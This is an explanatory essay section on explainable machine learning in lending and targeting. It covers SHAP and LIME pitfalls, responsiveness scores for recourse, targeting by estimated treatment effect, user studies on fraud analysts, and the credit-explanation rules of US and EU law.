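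Another test, infidelity, checks whether the features' scores predict how the output changes when the input changes. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, the most faithful scores for the bankruptcy and the bill are both zero, because neither removal changes the decision. If the analyst removes both at once, the scores have to add up to the whole decision.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that every use of an explanation requires faithfulness, but that the details of what this means depend on the use. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure ranks lists of a fixed length by their average Shapley-type contribution. The legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open, so even a single fixed model may have no single correct list of reasons.

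### What would change the decision

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders often choose the reasons they send to applicants by picking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The paper shows that these can be "reasons without recourse", where recourse means a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something within her control.

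In one of their examples, the most accurate model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000. That is 40 of the 160 people in the data, so the average prediction is 25%. An applicant over 60 with low savings gets a prediction of 0%. Revealing either feature first lowers the prediction from 25% to zero, and revealing the other then changes nothing. The SHAP values are therefore −12.5 points for age and −12.5 for savings. SHAP attributes half of the 25-point drop to savings, yet the model would refuse this applicant at any level of savings.

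Cheon and colleagues propose a score that measures recourse directly:

responsiveness of a feature = feasible changes to it that lead to approval / all feasible changes to it

The analyst first writes down how each feature can change. For example, applicants can't change their age at will, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history also makes the applicant older. A program then lists or samples the feasible values of one feature and runs the model on each.

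Take a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom the model refuses. It makes these decisions after each possible change:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| three loans to two | approve |
| three loans to one | refuse |
| three loans to none | approve |
| adding a guarantor | approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so that feature scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0.

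The example also shows a weakness of the score, since someone who learned only that the number of loans mattered might pay off two and still be refused. The basic score counts every change equally, although paying off one loan is usually easier than paying off three. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting the changes by difficulty when the analyst knows how difficult each one is.

They tested the usual practice on three public credit datasets: 5,842 home-equity borrowers from FICO, 1,000 German borrowers, and 120,268 people in a dataset called Give Me Some Credit. For each refused person, they listed up to four features, in line with US guidance on refusal letters. They counted a feature as responsive if changing it, along with anything that must change with it, could lead to approval. The table gives the results for two of their three model types:

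| Dataset and model | Refused people with no responsive feature | SHAP lists with no responsive feature | LIME lists with no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| FICO, XGBoost | 74.7% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
| German, logistic regression | 25.8% | 100% | 91.7% |
| German, XGBoost | 31.8% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
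| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

The first column of percentages gives the lowest possible failure rate, because no list can contain a responsive feature for someone who has none. A better choice of features could therefore fix only some of the failures of SHAP and LIME. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41% of refused people had a responsive feature. SHAP listed at least one for about 55% of those people, and LIME for about 18%. The count also leaves out people who could get approval only by changing several features together.

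In the German data, people could change only 9 of the 36 features. Leaving out the fixed features reduced SHAP's failure rate under logistic regression from 100% to 65.1%. On the FICO data, the same step reduced it only from 77.3% to 70.3%. Many features that people can change therefore still would not have changed the decision.

The learning algorithm affected recourse as well as the explanation. In the FICO data, the share of refused people whom no combination of feasible changes could help was 22.2% under logistic regression, 31.3% under a random forest and 53.1% under XGBoost, although the three models refused similar numbers of people. In the Give Me Some Credit data, the share was 15.6% under logistic regression and 0.2% under the random forest.

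The lists that Cheon and colleagues built from responsiveness scores contain only responsive features by construction. The results are also a best case, because a real borrower may face obstacles that the analyst did not specify.

A responsive feature can still be poor advice if the letter doesn't say how to change it. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features, one applicant was using 99% of the available credit. XGBoost would have approved this person at 66%, but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, if only income changed, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of SHAP or LIME lists contained a feature that led to approval when changed in the expected direction and continued to do so beyond some threshold.

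### What would change the outcome

A lower income might get that applicant a loan, but it is unlikely to help them repay it. Responsiveness scores describe the model's decision, and when there is confounding, changing a feature can change the decision without changing the outcome.

The same gap matters when an institution uses predicted risk to choose whom to help. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it, then

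effect of help for people with features x = average of Y(1) given x − average of Y(0) given x

A model trained on people who received no help estimates only how people do without it. Its important features predict who will do badly, and these may not be the features that predict who will respond to help.

Targeting by risk works well if help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, as with the drug that halves the risk of a heart attack, because the people at highest risk then gain the most. Other kinds of help can benefit people in the middle most. If a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of submitting a form by 1.3, someone with a 50% chance of submitting it rises to 56.5%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. Someone with a 5% chance gains only 1.4 points, and someone with a 95% chance gains 1.1.

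*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports something close to this second pattern in a field experiment at the City University of New York. In 2017, the university and the non-profit organisation ideas42 randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to receive extra texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid. The messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%, and from 38% to 50% in a second experiment in 2018.

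Because chance decided who got the messages in 2017, Athey and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if the colleges had sent them only to a selected half. They evaluated each selection rule on students whose data had not gone into building it:

| Half of the students who get the messages | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| those least likely to apply without them | less than a third |
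| a random half | half |
| those with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| those with the largest effects, as estimated by a simpler model | about 75% |

A causal forest is a random forest that looks for groups with different treatment effects instead of different outcomes. The simpler model took each student's predicted chance of applying and assumed that the messages multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount, as in the reminder example. It therefore gave priority to students with middling chances. The predictions of who would apply were useful, but choosing the students with the lowest chances did worse than choosing at random.

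An importance score can mislead here too. Athey and colleagues counted how often the causal forest split on each feature, and age, grades and course credits ranked near the top. They warn that this count doesn't show the direction or size of a feature's influence, and that it can understate the importance of yes-or-no features. One such feature, whether the student was still enrolled, separated strong from weak responders about as well as the forest's estimates did.

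The experiment was a limited test of targeting because its organisers had designed it to measure average effects, and the estimates for different kinds of students were noisy. The messages were also cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no evidence that they discouraged anyone from applying, so a college could send them to everybody.

Targeting matters more when help can backfire, as when a better deal meant to keep customers prompts them to leave. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, a phone company encouraged randomly chosen customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of the others. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports that the study's 65,000 customers did not all respond in the same way. Eva Ascarza, one of the researchers, suggests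 that the message alerted some people to how much they were spending.

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, compared the two kinds of targeting in two other field experiments. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern phone company offered extra credit to customers who topped up. Ascarza concluded that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to target. According to the American Marketing Association (2023), in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, choosing customers by their estimated response instead of their risk reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased departures.

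An agency may decide to help the people at greatest risk first because it believes they have the strongest claim, even if others would gain more. Athey and colleagues cite research on development aid that compares targeting by deprivation with targeting by impact. A risk score can support targeting by deprivation, but to target by impact an agency needs an experiment or another credible estimate of the effect of its help.

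### Whether explanations improve decisions

Officials and analysts also use local attributions to decide when to trust a model. In Thesis IV, De Unánue and Sobrino hold that an explanation is good if it leads people to make better decisions. As evidence that explanations often fail this test, they cite a fraud detection study by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

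The study used real transactions from an online retailer whose model automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones. Three professional analysts reviewed orders in between, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve an order, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders. In one condition, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In another they also saw the model's risk score, and in the other five they saw the data, the score and six features that supposedly explained the score. Two of these five explanations were fake. One used features chosen at random, and the other used irrelevant features such as the last digits of an internet address.

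Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value and a blocked honest order as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
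| with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| with random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding the real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. But it did make them more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP and 36% with LIME.

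Three analysts are too few to settle the question, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, so part of the delay may have come from getting used to explanations. Still, the study usefully corrects an earlier one with the same analysts, which found that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half of the orders were fraudulent, and the researchers counted every mistake equally.

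A larger study from the same field reached a similar result. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets. Participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in hidden features. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by about half.

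Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Greater confidence alone does not show this bias, because people can feel surer without following the model more often. The estimates are also imprecise, and for a typical version the data are compatible with effects from a 30% fall to a 50% rise in the odds of a correct decision. Standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which versions people found clear, so they can't replace a test with users.

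Other experiments have found benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts at a manufacturer had a median error rate one-fifth as high with an explainable system as with an unexplained one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that readers had not already noticed. The same may be true of the fraud analysts, who could already see the full transaction.

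The same may be true of explanations written by language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People improved more in studies where the AI gave an explanation, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models such as credit scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

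### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues read the rule as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A lender must therefore give reasons even to an applicant whom no change would help. A list of responsive features could supplement those reasons but not replace them.

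The official commentary on Regulation B leaves lenders a good deal of freedom. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A letter may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so it can lawfully omit the direction of change that some of the applicants in the Give Me Some Credit data would have needed. The commentary also accepts several ways of selecting reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the main reason:

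| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| credit history | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| income | 15 | 30 | 38 |

This person falls furthest short on credit history (25 points) when compared with all applicants, but on income (23 points) when compared with those who just passed. A letter based on either comparison would comply.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts purely automated decisions about people and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The court suggested that it could be enough to show how far different data would have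 changed the result, which is closer to a responsiveness score than to a SHAP value.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A postponement could affect when borrowers can use the right, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

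These provisions concern only the decision the institution made, so a letter can be accurate and lawful even if an equally accurate model would have refused the same person for other reasons. They do not require the lender to check how often that happens.

Language models that write the reasons could widen this gap. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), five open models explained why a system had denied requests that broke several rules at once. When two models each gave a single reason, they chose the same one 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the pair. That is above chance, but the reason a person receives would still often depend on the model. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real mortgage applications, changing only whether the property was in a mostly White or a minority neighbourhood. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. Among New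 York applications it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for White ones.

A lender could go further than the law requires when it chooses a model. Cheon and colleagues point out that an analyst needs to work out each applicant's feasible changes only once and can then test any number of models on them. If two models predict repayment about equally well, the lender could choose the one that leaves fewer refused applicants with no way to get approval.
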